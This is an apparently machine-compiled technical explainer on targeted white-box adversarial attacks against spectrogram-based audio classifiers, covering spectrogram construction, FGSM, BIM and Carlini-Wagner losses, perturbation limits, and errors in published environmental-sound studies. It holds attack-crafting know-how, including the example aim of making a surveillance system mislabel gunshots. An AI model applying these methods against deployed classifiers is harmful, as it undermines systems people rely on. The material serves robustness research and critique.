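# Targeted White-Box Attacks on Spectrogram-Based Audio Classifiers

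## How spectrogram classifiers work and what an attack on one is

An audio classifier assigns a sound recording a label from a fixed list, such as "siren" or "dog bark" for street noise, or "jazz" or "reggae" for music. Many classifiers first convert the recording into a spectrogram, an array that holds the signal's strength at each moment and frequency, and then run a neural network on that array much as an image classifier does on a photograph. In a targeted white-box attack, someone who knows the network's weights computes a slightly altered input to which the network assigns a label the attacker chose in advance.

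The method came from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could change an image network's classification with pixel changes too small to notice, and they named the altered images "adversarial examples". Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015), in *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, applied the technique to networks that sort music by genre from its spectra, mainly because they suspected that such networks scored well on benchmarks without having learned much about music. Researchers at the École de technologie supérieure in Montreal later studied the attacks as a security problem for classifiers of environmental sound, and they produced much of the evidence on wavelet spectrograms.

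### From samples to a spectrogram

A digital recording is a list of amplitude samples. Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, cut music excerpts with 22,050 samples per second into five-second segments, so one segment is a list of 110,250 numbers. They slid a window of 512 samples (about 23 milliseconds) along the segment in hops of 256 samples and took the Fourier transform of each windowed frame. This is the short-time Fourier transform, or STFT. For a waveform a, a window w of N samples and a hop of H samples, its value at frequency bin k and frame u is

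$$A[k,u]=\sum_{l=0}^{N-1} w[l]\,a[l+uH]\,e^{-j2\pi kl/N}$$

The sum multiplies a short frame of sound by a complex wave of a single frequency, and the result is large when the frame contains a component near that frequency. The window, usually the bell-shaped Hann window, fades the edges of the frame so that cutting the signal does not add frequencies. With these settings, the bins are about 43 Hz apart. The spectrum of a real-valued signal is symmetric, so only 512/2 + 1 = 257 bins are distinct.

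Without padding, there would be 429 frames. Koerich and colleagues report 431, the count that results when the software pads both ends of the segment by half a window. Their array therefore has 431 × 257 = 110,767 values, slightly more than the 110,250 samples it came from. Size can't make an STFT array of this kind easier to attack than the waveform unless later steps shrink the array. This conflicts with a common argument in the field. Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2019), in *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, argue that waveforms are hard to attack because five seconds of audio have 110,250 points, and that two-dimensional arrays are easier in this respect.

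Each A[k,u] is a complex number with a magnitude and a phase, and classifiers drop the phase. Kereliuk and colleagues kept the magnitude, *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers* (Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal, 2020) defines the spectrogram as its square, and Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich took its logarithm. Altering such an array does not directly produce an altered sound, because the phase is missing and because neighbouring frames share samples, so an arbitrary array may not be the spectrogram of any recording.

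Many systems compress the array further into a mel spectrogram, which pools the frequency bins into fewer bands. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly matching how listeners judge pitch. To compute it, the system multiplies each frame by a fixed matrix of band weights and usually takes the logarithm of the result. Koerich and colleagues used 64 bands, which reduces the array to 431 × 64 = 27,584 values, a quarter of the waveform's length. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) describes the log-mel spectrogram as a common input for audio classifiers because it is compact and fits the ear's frequency resolution.

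Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) require one more step. A discrete cosine transform turns each log-mel frame into a series of coefficients, and the program keeps only the first few, which describe the broad shape of the spectrum but not its fine detail. Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2022) tried 13, 20 and 40 coefficients per frame in *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models*.

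### Wavelet spectrograms and the name "DWT"

The STFT applies one window length to all frequencies. A 23-millisecond window holds a single cycle of a 43 Hz hum and more than two hundred cycles of a 10 kHz hiss, so it is cramped for the hum and needlessly long for the hiss. A wavelet transform changes the length of its probe along with the frequency. The probe is a short oscillation, the mother wavelet, which the program stretches or squeezes by a scale s. A popular choice is the complex Morlet wavelet, a complex wave under a Gaussian bell. Torrence and Compo (1998), in *A Practical Guide to Wavelet Analysis*, write it as

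$$\psi_0(\eta)=\pi^{-1/4}\,e^{j\omega_0\eta}\,e^{-\eta^2/2},\qquad \omega_0=6$$

and define the continuous wavelet transform of a sampled signal as

$$W(s,n)=\sum_{n'} a[n']\;\psi^{*}\!\left(\frac{(n'-n)\,\delta t}{s}\right)$$

Here δt is the time between samples, the asterisk denotes the complex conjugate, and ψ is ψ₀ rescaled to have the same energy at every scale. Small scales locate a brief event precisely in time but blur its frequency, and large scales do the opposite. The wavelet spectrogram is the magnitude |W(s,n)| plotted over time and scale.

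The environmental-sound papers call this representation "DWT", for discrete wavelet transform, and the name is misleading. The textbook discrete transform runs the signal through a low-pass and a high-pass filter, throws away every second output sample, and repeats the procedure on the low-pass half. In its standard orthogonal form it produces about as many coefficients as there were samples. Sallo and colleagues define their "DWT" differently:

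$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{|s|}}\int a(t)\,\psi\!\left(\frac{t-\tau}{s}\right)dt$$

This is the continuous wavelet transform, with τ as the position in time. They use it with the complex Morlet wavelet and take the magnitude. Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2019) give the same integral and name it correctly, but call its sampled version DWT. Their Morlet formula is a real cosine form. If the code follows the formulas, results for "DWT" models apply to a sampled continuous transform.

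Torrence and Compo point out that a non-orthogonal analysis of this kind is highly redundant at large scales, where values at neighbouring times are correlated. An attacker who edits the array cell by cell can easily break those correlations and produce a picture that no recording would give.

### From the array to a label

Classifiers usually rescale their input before the main network processes it. Kereliuk and colleagues subtracted the training-set mean from each input value and divided by the standard deviation, using a linear layer at the front of the network, so the raw input was still a magnitude spectrum. In their 2022 paper, Esmaeilpour and colleagues resized all spectrograms to 128 by 128 cells and described them as 8-bit colour images with a maximum intensity of 255. A perturbation of 0.01 is a quite different change in these two set-ups, which is one reason attack strengths are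 hard to compare between papers.

The network is usually convolutional. In Koerich and colleagues' network, the first layer slides 32 small filters, each 3 by 3 cells, over the spectrogram, computes a weighted sum at every position, and sets negative sums to zero. A second layer of 32 filters works on the output of the first, and a pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block, which halves both dimensions. Two layers of 64 filters and another pooling step follow, then a layer of 1,024 units connected to every output of the previous layer, then ten outputs, one per genre. Kereliuk and colleagues used much taller filters, 400 frequency bins by 4 frames, because the harmonics of a musical note spread across a large part of the spectrum. Some newer classifiers are not convolutional. The targets in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2026)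 include the Audio Spectrogram Transformer as well as a convolutional network called CNN14. The attacks still apply because they require only a usable gradient from the architecture.

The raw output scores are the logits z₁, …, z_K for K classes. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

The label is the class with the largest p, which is also the class with the largest logit. To label a full track, Koerich and colleagues split each 30-second excerpt into 21 overlapping segments, classified each segment and took a majority vote. The vote raised accuracy on mel spectrograms from 75.29% to 81.87%. It also makes the track harder to attack, because changing one segment's label usually doesn't change the track's label.

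### What the attacker computes

Training a classifier requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. The standard choice is cross-entropy, J = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to class y. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. During training, the program computes the gradient of J with respect to the weights and adjusts them, while the recordings stay fixed.

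An attack swaps the roles. The weights stay fixed, the input varies, and the same backpropagation routine delivers the gradient of J with respect to every cell of the spectrogram. The result is an array of the same shape as the input, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that cell grows. For cross-entropy towards a class t the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x J=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(p_i-\mathbf{1}[i=t]\right)\nabla_x z_i$$

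where x is the spectrogram and the bracket equals 1 for the class t and 0 for all others. A step against this gradient pushes the logit of t up and the other logits down, with the most weight on whichever rivals are currently the most probable. A targeted attack descends the loss for the attacker's chosen class, while an untargeted one climbs the loss for the true class.

Kereliuk and colleagues, citing earlier work on images by Goodfellow and colleagues, explain that a tiny change can be enough because each cell's effect on the loss is minute but the total grows with the number of input dimensions. For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes by roughly the sum, over all cells, of the gradient times the perturbation. Suppose, for illustration, that every gradient entry in the 110,767-cell array has size 0.01. Changing each cell by 0.001 in the direction that helps the attack shifts the loss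 by about 1.1. With random signs, the same changes mostly cancel and typically shift the loss by about 0.003.

Szegedy and colleagues compared computed perturbations with random noise on images of handwritten digits. Computed perturbations with a standard deviation of 0.063, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, yet about half were still classified correctly. An adversarial example is an input close to a legitimate one, by some stated measure of distance, with a perturbation computed to make the network misclassify it.

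White-box access lets the attacker compute the gradient. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define it as complete access to the network, including its architecture and all its parameters. Koerich and colleagues write that the attacker must also have the training data, but their formula for the attack uses only the weights, the input and a label. Besides the weights, the attacker needs to know the window, hop, mel bands and rescaling used in preprocessing. Most attacks on spectrograms also assume that the attacker can feed an altered array directly to the network, whereas a deployed system would accept a sound and compute the array itself.

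### Measuring the size of a change

Papers state the size of a perturbation in one of three norms, which Carlini and Wagner set out as follows.

- L0 counts the cells that differ from the original.
- L2 is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single cell.

Two perturbations with the same L2 size can have very different L∞ and L0 sizes. Adding 0.01 to every cell of the 431-by-257 array gives a perturbation with an L∞ size of 0.01, an L2 size of about 3.3 and an L0 size of 110,767. Changing a single cell by about 3.3 gives the same L2 size, but the L∞ size is more than 300 times as large and the L0 size is 1. The L2 size of a uniform change also depends on the size of the array. Adding 0.01 to every cell of the 64-band mel spectrogram gives an L2 size of only about 1.7, so the same L2 limit is not equally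 strict for both representations.

Carlini and Wagner concede that no such norm perfectly measures human perception, and they were writing about images, where the norm at least applies to what people see. People hear the audio, not its spectrogram. Adding a fixed amount to cells on a logarithmic scale multiplies loud and near-silent cells by the same factor. On a linear scale, the same amount may be negligible in a loud cell but far larger than the original value of a quiet one.

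### The datasets

The experiments repeatedly use four datasets. ESC-50 has 2,000 five-second recordings in 50 classes of environmental sound, from animals to household noises. ESC-10 is a subset of ESC-50 with 400 recordings in ten classes, such as rain, chainsaw and rooster. UrbanSound8K has 8,732 clips of up to four seconds in ten classes of city sound, including sirens, drilling and gunshots, and researchers were still using it as an attack benchmark in 2026. GTZAN has 1,000 music excerpts of 30 seconds, 100 for each of ten genres.

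GTZAN has well-known faults, including duplicate recordings, distorted files and mislabelled tracks. When Kereliuk and colleagues removed 70 files and made sure that no artist appeared in both the training and test sets, the accuracy of one of their systems fell to 49.0%, from 81.2% on a random split. Koerich and colleagues, who shuffled the files at random, argue that the faults don't affect their work because they study vulnerability, not accuracy. This argument is fair for whether an attack succeeds, but less convincing for how much damage it does. They report the damage as a fall in accuracy, and shared artists and duplicates probably inflate the accuracy before the attack.

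## Forcing a chosen class and forcing any error

Untargeted and targeted attacks are both optimisation problems over the perturbation δ. Write x for the original spectrogram, y for its true class, t for the chosen class, and J(x, k) for the cross-entropy loss towards class k. Under a perturbation limit ε, the untargeted attacker tries to solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} J(x+\delta,\,y)$$

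and the targeted attacker tries to solve

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} J(x+\delta,\,t),\qquad t\neq y$$

### Changing the label and the sign

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest attack that comes in both versions. It computes the gradient once and moves every cell of the spectrogram by ε, up or down depending on the gradient's sign in that cell:

$$\text{untargeted:}\quad x'=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

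$$\text{targeted:}\quad x'=x-\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,t)\big)$$

The untargeted formula becomes targeted when t replaces y and a minus sign replaces the plus, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes for the iterated version of the method. Both changes are necessary. A plus sign with the chosen class makes that class less likely, and a minus sign with the true class makes the classifier more confident in the correct answer. Prinz and Flexer (2020), in *End-to-End Adversarial White Box Attacks on Music Instrument Classification*, follow this convention on audio, using gradient ascent on the true label for untargeted attacks and gradient descent on the target label for targeted ones.

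The gradient formula for cross-entropy shows where each version pushes. Rearranged, the directions before taking the sign are

$$\nabla_x J(x,y)=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,(\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y),\qquad -\nabla_x J(x,t)=\sum_{i\neq t}p_i\,(\nabla_x z_t-\nabla_x z_i)$$

An untargeted step favours each wrong class in proportion to its current probability, so it tends to push the classifier towards the second most probable class, whereas a targeted step always favours t. The two steps have the same direction when there are only two classes, but with more, the untargeted attacker cannot control which wrong class the classifier chooses. When Prinz and Flexer allowed their untargeted attacks larger perturbations, their classifier labelled more and more recordings of various instruments as "gong", "harmonica" or "hi-hat".

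### The logit margin

An attacker can also skip the probabilities and work with the logits. Carlini and Wagner built their attack on the gap between the chosen class and its strongest competitor:

$$f_{\text{targeted}}(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}z_i-z_t,\;-\kappa\Big)$$

Esmaeilpour and colleagues print this formula in their 2022 paper on environmental sound, together with the untargeted counterpart:

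$$f_{\text{untargeted}}(x')=\max\Big(z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i,\;-\kappa\Big)$$

The attacker minimises the loss both when forcing a chosen class and when forcing any error; only the order of subtraction is reversed. The targeted loss is positive while another class leads, zero at a tie and negative once the chosen class is ahead. The confidence margin κ sets how large that lead must be. When the lead reaches κ, the loss stops falling and the optimiser only shrinks the perturbation.

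A lead of κ in the logits makes the chosen class e^κ times as probable as the runner-up. For ten classes, κ = 0 can leave the chosen class with barely more than 10% probability, because the other nine may be almost as probable. With κ = 5, its probability is at least 94%. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 when looking for the smallest change.

Higher confidence requires a larger perturbation. Prinz and Flexer cite work on music genre recognition in which Kereliuk and colleagues set a confidence level for the output and made the classifier assign audio files to every available genre. The average SNR fell from 34.5 dB at a confidence of 0.5 to 26.8 dB at 0.9, a drop that corresponds to almost six times the perturbation power.

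Carlini and Wagner preferred the margin to cross-entropy for two reasons. On handwritten digits with random targets, both losses reached the target every time, but the average L2 size of the perturbation was 3.47 with the margin and 4.35 with cross-entropy. The margin also worked against very confident classifiers. They tested networks trained with defensive distillation, a defence that raised the average sum of the logits' absolute values from 5.8 to 482. With logits this large, 32-bit arithmetic rounded the softmax probabilities to exactly 0 and 1, so the gradient vanished and the older attack, which relied on cross-entropy, failed. It worked again with the margin loss, which does not use the softmax.

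### Why a chosen class costs at least as much

A classifier divides the space of all possible spectrograms into regions, one for each class. Let d_k be the distance from the original spectrogram to the region of class k, in whatever norm the attacker uses. Then the smallest perturbation that causes any error has size

$$d_{\text{any}}=\min_{k\neq y}d_k\;\le\;d_t$$

Any perturbation within the limit that forces the target class also causes an error, but some perturbations within the limit cause other errors instead. The smallest perturbation that forces the target class is the same size as the smallest that causes any error only if no other wrong class is closer than the target.

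A linear classifier makes the difference easy to compute. Suppose it gives a spectrogram the logits 2.0 for the true class A, 1.5 for B and 0 for C, and that the weight differences w_A − w_B and w_A − w_C both have an L2 norm of 1. A perturbation δ changes the gap between the logits of A and B by (w_A − w_B)·δ, which can't exceed the L2 norm of δ, and the same limit applies to A and C. Closing the gap between A and B, the smallest change that causes an error, therefore takes a perturbation with a norm of at least 0.5, while forcing C takes at least 2.0. An attacker limited to a norm of 1.0 can force an error on this spectrogram but can't force C.

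Forcing class C can take a perturbation larger than 2.0, because C has to overtake B as well as A. If the two weight differences are at right angles, 2.0 is enough. If the angle between them is 60 degrees, the perturbation that closes A's lead over C fastest also raises B's score relative to A's, so when C draws level with A at 2.0, B is ahead of both by 0.5. The smallest perturbation that brings C level with both A and B has a size of about 2.08.

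Under an L∞ limit, the change per cell is far smaller, but the ratio can be the same. If the weight differences have unit length and are spread evenly over the 110,767 cells of the STFT array described earlier, closing a gap of 0.5 takes a change of about 0.0015 per cell, and closing a gap of 2.0 takes about 0.006.

Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit changes almost linearly along the straight line from an original image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9, even though neural networks are not linear. The table shows how, in their tests, the choice of target affected the average L2 size of their own attack's perturbations, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and the share of images on which FGSM reached the target. MNIST contains handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs, both in ten classes, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes. For ImageNet, the easiest-class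 column gives the results of an untargeted attack, and the hardest-class column gives those of an attack targeting the least likely class.

| Images | Measure | Easiest class | Random class | Hardest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L2 size | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| MNIST | FGSM success | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 size | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM success | 99% | 51% | 1% |
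| ImageNet | L2 size | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| ImageNet | FGSM success | 100% | 2% | 0% |

On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed a perturbation three times as large to reach a random target class as to cause any error, and seven times as large to reach the least likely class. It still succeeded on every image. FGSM mostly failed to reach the target, even though Carlini and Wagner searched over ε and accepted a change of any size. FGSM computes only one gradient, at the original image, and a single large step in that direction is much more likely to end in some wrong class than in a particular one.

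The inequality compares the smallest perturbations that exist, but a given algorithm may find a much larger one. Prinz and Flexer, for instance, got their quietest perturbations from a targeted attack. Its loss penalized the size of the perturbation, and their untargeted attacks had no such penalty.

### Choosing the target

Carlini and Wagner's "average case" draws the target uniformly from the incorrect classes. Sallo et al. and Esmaeilpour et al. also drew wrong labels at random. A random target gives a fair average over classes, but the average doesn't show how much easy and hard targets differ. On MNIST, the perturbations for hard targets were roughly twice as large in L2 norm as those for easy ones.

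In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) targeted the class to which the network gives the lowest probability. They did this because an untargeted attack on ImageNet often produces an uninteresting mistake, such as taking one breed of sled dog for another. The least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so a successful attack has to make the network mistake a dog for something like an airplane. They considered untargeted attacks sufficient for datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have few classes, all clearly distinct.

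Environmental sound probably doesn't qualify for this exemption. UrbanSound8K has only ten classes, but they include similar sounds such as "drilling" and "jackhammer", or "engine idling" and "air conditioner". An attack that swaps the labels within such a pair may do little more than change a close decision.

The least likely class can be easier to reach than a more likely one. In a linear classifier, the distance to a class depends on the gap between the logits divided by the length of the weight difference. A class with a gap of 2.0 and a weight difference of length 5 needs a perturbation of 0.4, less than the 0.5 that class B needed in the example above. An attacker has to try every class to find the hardest one.

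Targeting every incorrect class takes nine attacks per recording for UrbanSound8K and 49 for ESC-50. Carlini and Wagner did this for their ten-class datasets and reported the easiest and the hardest result for each image. For ImageNet, they sampled 100 classes to save time.

A fixed target is closest to what an attacker with a practical aim would want, such as making a surveillance system label every gunshot as street music. Prinz and Flexer tried to get all their recordings classified as "accordion", one of the hardest classes to reach in their earlier tests. One of their two targeted attacks failed on only four recordings, all of gongs or male singers. Its average SNR was 37.4 dB, compared with 43 dB or more for the same attack with random targets, though the settings differed. A result for one fixed class does not carry over to the others. "Gong" would probably have been an easier target,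 because large perturbations tended to push recordings toward that class anyway.

### Fooling rate and targeted success rate

For N altered spectrograms x′ₙ with true classes yₙ and targets tₙ, and with C(x′ₙ) as the label the classifier gives, the two measures of success are

$$\text{fooling rate}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[C(x'_n)\neq y_n],\qquad \text{targeted success rate}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[C(x'_n)=t_n]$$

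The targeted success rate cannot exceed the fooling rate, but it can be much lower. In the linear example with the 60-degree angle, suppose the attacker aims for C with a limit of 1.5 and changes the input in the direction that reduces A's lead over C fastest. At the limit, B leads A by 0.25 and C is still 0.5 behind A. The attack has failed to produce C, but it still counts toward the fooling rate.

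An attack that ignores the target class sometimes produces it by chance. If the attack fools the classifier in 98% of cases and the target is a random wrong class, it produces the target in 98/9 ≈ 11% of cases with ten classes and in 98/49 = 2% with fifty.

Errors that the classifier makes without any attack also inflate the fooling rate. The best MFCC classifier in Esmaeilpour and colleagues' main comparison for ESC-50 was 70.2% accurate. In an unfiltered batch, almost 30% of the recordings would therefore count as fooled before the attack changed any cells. The targeted success rate with random targets would start at about 0.6%, because an existing error matches a random wrong label one time in 49. Carlini and Wagner avoided this problem on ImageNet by attacking only images that the network had classified correctly.

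### What the environmental-sound papers call "targeted"

Sallo et al. and Esmaeilpour et al. both describe their tests as a mixture of targeted and untargeted attacks, but they disagree about whether FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM) and DeepFool are targeted. BIM repeats the FGSM step and keeps the result within the limit. DeepFool treats the network as locally linear and moves towards the nearest class boundary.

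| Attack | Sallo and colleagues | Esmaeilpour and colleagues, description | Esmaeilpour and colleagues, settings | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | targeted | targeted | targeted, random wrong label | raises the loss on the true class (2022 paper only) |
| BIM | targeted, random wrong label | untargeted | absent from the list of targeted attacks | raises the loss on the true class (both papers) |
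| DeepFool | untargeted | targeted in the text, untargeted in the overview table | absent from the list of targeted attacks | moves to the nearest boundary (both papers) |

For FGSM, Esmaeilpour and colleagues write that the attack aims at a wrong label the adversary has chosen in advance, yet their formula adds the sign of ∇J(x, l). The label l must be the true class, because they write l′ for the target in every other attack and use l for the true class in their untargeted margin loss. Even if l were the target, the formula would be wrong, because the plus sign would move the spectrogram away from the target. The same formula and description appear in an earlier version of the study, *From Sound Representation to Model Robustness* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2020). Sallo and colleagues call FGSM a standard targeted attack but do not give its formula.

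Papers are inconsistent about whether BIM is targeted. The 2022 paper calls it the iterative version of FGSM but places it in the opposite category from FGSM. Sallo and colleagues say they drew random wrong labels for every attack except DeepFool, which makes BIM targeted, but their BIM formula increases the loss for "the label of x".

The 2022 paper is inconsistent about whether DeepFool is targeted. The text reports a targeted version, with results averaged over the available labels, but the overview table lists the attack as untargeted. The printed condition requires only that the sign of the classifier's output change, which any error would satisfy. Carlini and Wagner also describe DeepFool as untargeted.

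A wrong formula does not prove that the code was wrong. Carlini and Wagner mistakenly print the cross-entropy objective with a minus sign, and minimising it as printed would push an image away from the target. But they counted an attack as successful only if it produced the target label, and the attack with this objective succeeded on every image, so the code must have used the correct sign. The same check is impossible for Esmaeilpour and colleagues' results because they define the fooling rate as the share of crafted spectrograms that are misclassified, so an attack that ignored the target would score just as well.

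The scores suggest that FGSM caused arbitrary errors rather than forcing a chosen class. In the 27 comparisons of MFCC, STFT and wavelet classifiers, FGSM scored between 0.91 and 0.99 with a single gradient. Carlini and Wagner's one-step attack reached random targets on only 42% and 51% of images in two ten-class image datasets. Spectrogram classifiers may behave differently from image classifiers, but a near-perfect success rate from one step, on ESC-50 as well as on the ten-class audio datasets, would be surprising for a targeted attack and unsurprising for an untargeted one.

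It is also unclear whether the scores are the share of spectrograms misclassified. The 2022 tables give the fooling rate as an "AUC score", the area under a curve. The paper calls this curve the ROC and expands the abbreviation as "region of convergence", but the standard ROC curve is the receiver operating characteristic, which plots true positives against false positives as a decision threshold moves. The paper's discussion mentions fooling rates higher than 95%, but an area of 0.95 under such a curve does not mean that 95% of the spectrograms were misclassified.

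The confusion over targets largely doesn't affect comparisons of representations under one attack, provided that the same code was used for each representation. On ESC-10, FGSM scored 0.965 to 0.982 against STFT classifiers and 0.907 to 0.946 against wavelet classifiers. This gap reflects how easily the attack caused an error, whatever its target.

Comparisons between attacks are much weaker, because reaching one chosen class and reaching any wrong class differ in difficulty. Esmaeilpour and colleagues claim that their targeted DeepFool is faster and more destructive than BIM, which they treat as untargeted. Their tables don't support the claim that it is more destructive, because DeepFool scored higher than the stronger version of BIM in only 10 of the 27 comparisons. Averages over all six attacks have the same weakness as comparisons between them. The BIM results of the two papers also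 can't be pooled if one group drew target labels and the other did not.

The confusion probably matters less for Sallo and colleagues, because they used FGSM only to generate extra training examples, not to measure how often attacks succeed. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), a study of image networks, compared one-step attacks that raise the training loss with others that aim at a random class or the least likely one. Training on one of these methods was enough to make a network robust to all of them, although some worked better for training than others.

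The 2022 paper does give properly targeted formulas for two attacks, Carlini and Wagner's and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which alters the few spectrogram cells that most favour the chosen class. Even for these, the paper's tables include as successes spectrograms that ended in a third class, neither the original nor the chosen one. If the scores are read as proportions, they are therefore upper bounds on the targeted success rate. The true rate for Carlini and Wagner's attack may be close to that bound, since its margin loss reaches zero only when the chosen class scores at least as high as every other class, but this cannot be confirmed under the paper's definition of success.

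## Perturbation limits and attacks by gradient steps

A gradient-based attack can keep changing a spectrogram until nothing of the original is left, so the attacker sets a limit, ε, on the change. Papers often give ε as a number alone, such as 8, 3 or 0.0015, which readers can't interpret without knowing the norm, the array the limit applies to and the scale of its values.

### What a limit allows in each domain

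Suppose a program draws a logarithmic spectrogram as an 8-bit greyscale image, with white for the loudest cell and black for any cell at least 80 dB quieter. The 256 grey levels have 255 steps between them, so each step is 80/255 ≈ 0.31 dB. An L∞ limit of 8 levels lets the attacker raise or lower each cell by up to about 2.5 dB, and the full change multiplies the cell's magnitude by 1.34 or 0.75. If the image spanned 40 dB instead of 80, the same limit would allow half as many decibels.

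Esmaeilpour and colleagues don't give the decibel range of their 8-bit colour images. An attacker who changes the red, green and blue values separately can produce a colour that isn't on the colour map and so doesn't correspond to any magnitude.

The table uses illustrative numbers to show what an L∞ limit allows in several kinds of array. The picture row also applies to a wavelet spectrogram drawn in decibels.

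| Array | Limit | What the attacker may do |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform, samples from −1 to 1 | 0.01 | Change each sample by 1% of full scale, in loud and quiet passages alike |
| Magnitude spectrogram, linear scale | 0.01 | Add the same magnitude to a loud cell and a nearly silent one |
| 8-bit picture spanning 80 dB | 8 | Change each cell by 2.5 dB |
| Decibel spectrogram divided by a standard deviation of 20 dB | 0.1 | Change each cell by 2 dB |
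| MFCCs of 64 mel bands in decibels, orthonormal transform | 8 | With one coefficient, shift all 64 bands by about 1 dB (root mean square) |

L2 limits are harder to interpret because they depend on the number of cells. Sallo and colleagues report an L2 limit of 3 for spectrograms of 1568 by 768 cells. Spread evenly over all 1,204,224 cells, that is 3/√1,204,224 ≈ 0.0027 per cell. They give neither the units nor the range of the cell values, and the range determines how much the attacker can change. If the values run from 0 to 1, the attacker can change almost half of all cells by one grey level (1/255), but if they run from 0 to 255, the attacker can change only nine cells by one level.

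Sallo and colleagues describe the number 3 as the largest perturbation their attacks needed to reach a score of 0.9, averaged over the attacks. They only later imposed it as a limit, on attacks against retrained classifiers.

Both Montreal papers give a smallest ε for the individual attacks but no largest one. Esmaeilpour and colleagues allow values from 0.001 "to any possible supremum", and Sallo and colleagues write ε ≥ 0.0015. On a scale from 0 to 255, rounding the picture to whole levels would erase a change of 0.001. Without an upper limit on ε, success is trivial. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half the range can turn any image into a uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly. The same applies to a spectrogram picture.

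### Signal-to-noise ratio

Audio papers often measure the perturbation on the waveform instead. For original samples a[n] and changes δ[n], the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_n a[n]^2}{\sum_n \delta[n]^2}=20\log_{10}\frac{\|a\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}\ \text{dB}$$

A perturbation with 10% of the signal's root-mean-square amplitude gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, and one with 1% gives 40 dB. Requiring at least 40 dB therefore limits the L2 norm of each recording's perturbation to 1% of the recording's L2 norm.

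SNR averages over the whole recording, so a perturbation can be audible even when the SNR is high. In a five-second clip with a half-second dog bark at an amplitude of 1 and background noise at 0.001 for the rest, almost all the energy is in the bark. A steady perturbation at 40 dB SNR has an amplitude of about 0.003, which is 10 dB stronger than the background during the quiet four and a half seconds. Masking thresholds address this problem by estimating how much noise the ear misses at each moment and frequency.

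A limit on changes to the spectrogram does not fix the SNR, even roughly. If the attacker keeps the original phase and moves every cell of the 80 dB picture by the full 8 levels (2.5 dB), the change in each cell has 6% to 11% of that cell's energy, ignoring conflicts between overlapping frames, so the SNR is between 9.5 and 12 dB. If the attacker makes the same changes only in quiet cells that together hold a millionth of the recording's energy, the L∞ size is still 8 levels, but the SNR is about 70 dB. An L2 limit on the picture doesn't fix the SNR either, because it also ignores how much energy the changed cells hold.

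### One step

The fast gradient sign method, introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), exactly solves a simplified problem in which the loss is linear around the input. A perturbation δ then changes the loss by the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all cells. In a targeted attack, g is the gradient ∇ₓJ(x, t).

An L∞ limit applies to each cell separately, so the sum is smallest when every cell moves the full ε in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient entry. This lowers the estimated loss by ε times the sum of all |gᵢ|. The size of a gradient entry does not affect how far its cell moves. After the step, the program replaces any value outside the valid range, such as 258 in an 8-bit picture, with the nearest valid value.

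With an L2 limit, the best linear step is −εg/‖g‖₂ instead. This step changes each cell in proportion to its gradient and leaves most of a typical spectrogram nearly unchanged. Esmaeilpour and colleagues give the untargeted versions of both steps.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* presents the method partly as evidence for the hypothesis that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. In untargeted attacks, one image network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

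### Many small steps

The basic iterative method, BIM, computes a new gradient after each small step. In targeted form it starts from x′₀ = x and repeats

$$x'_{n+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x'_n-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x'_n,t)\big)\big\}$$

Four settings govern the attack, and papers easily confuse them. The step size α is how far a cell moves in one iteration. The limit ε is how far it may end up from its original value. The iteration count K is the number of updates, each of which costs one gradient. The valid range is the set of values the array can hold, such as 0 to 255 for an 8-bit picture. *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, which introduced BIM, enforces the limit and the range in one formula:

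$$\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x'\}=\min\big\{255,\;x+\varepsilon,\;\max\{0,\;x-\varepsilon,\;x'\}\big\}$$

A cell with the value 5 and a limit of 8 may therefore move between 0 and 13, not between −3 and 13.

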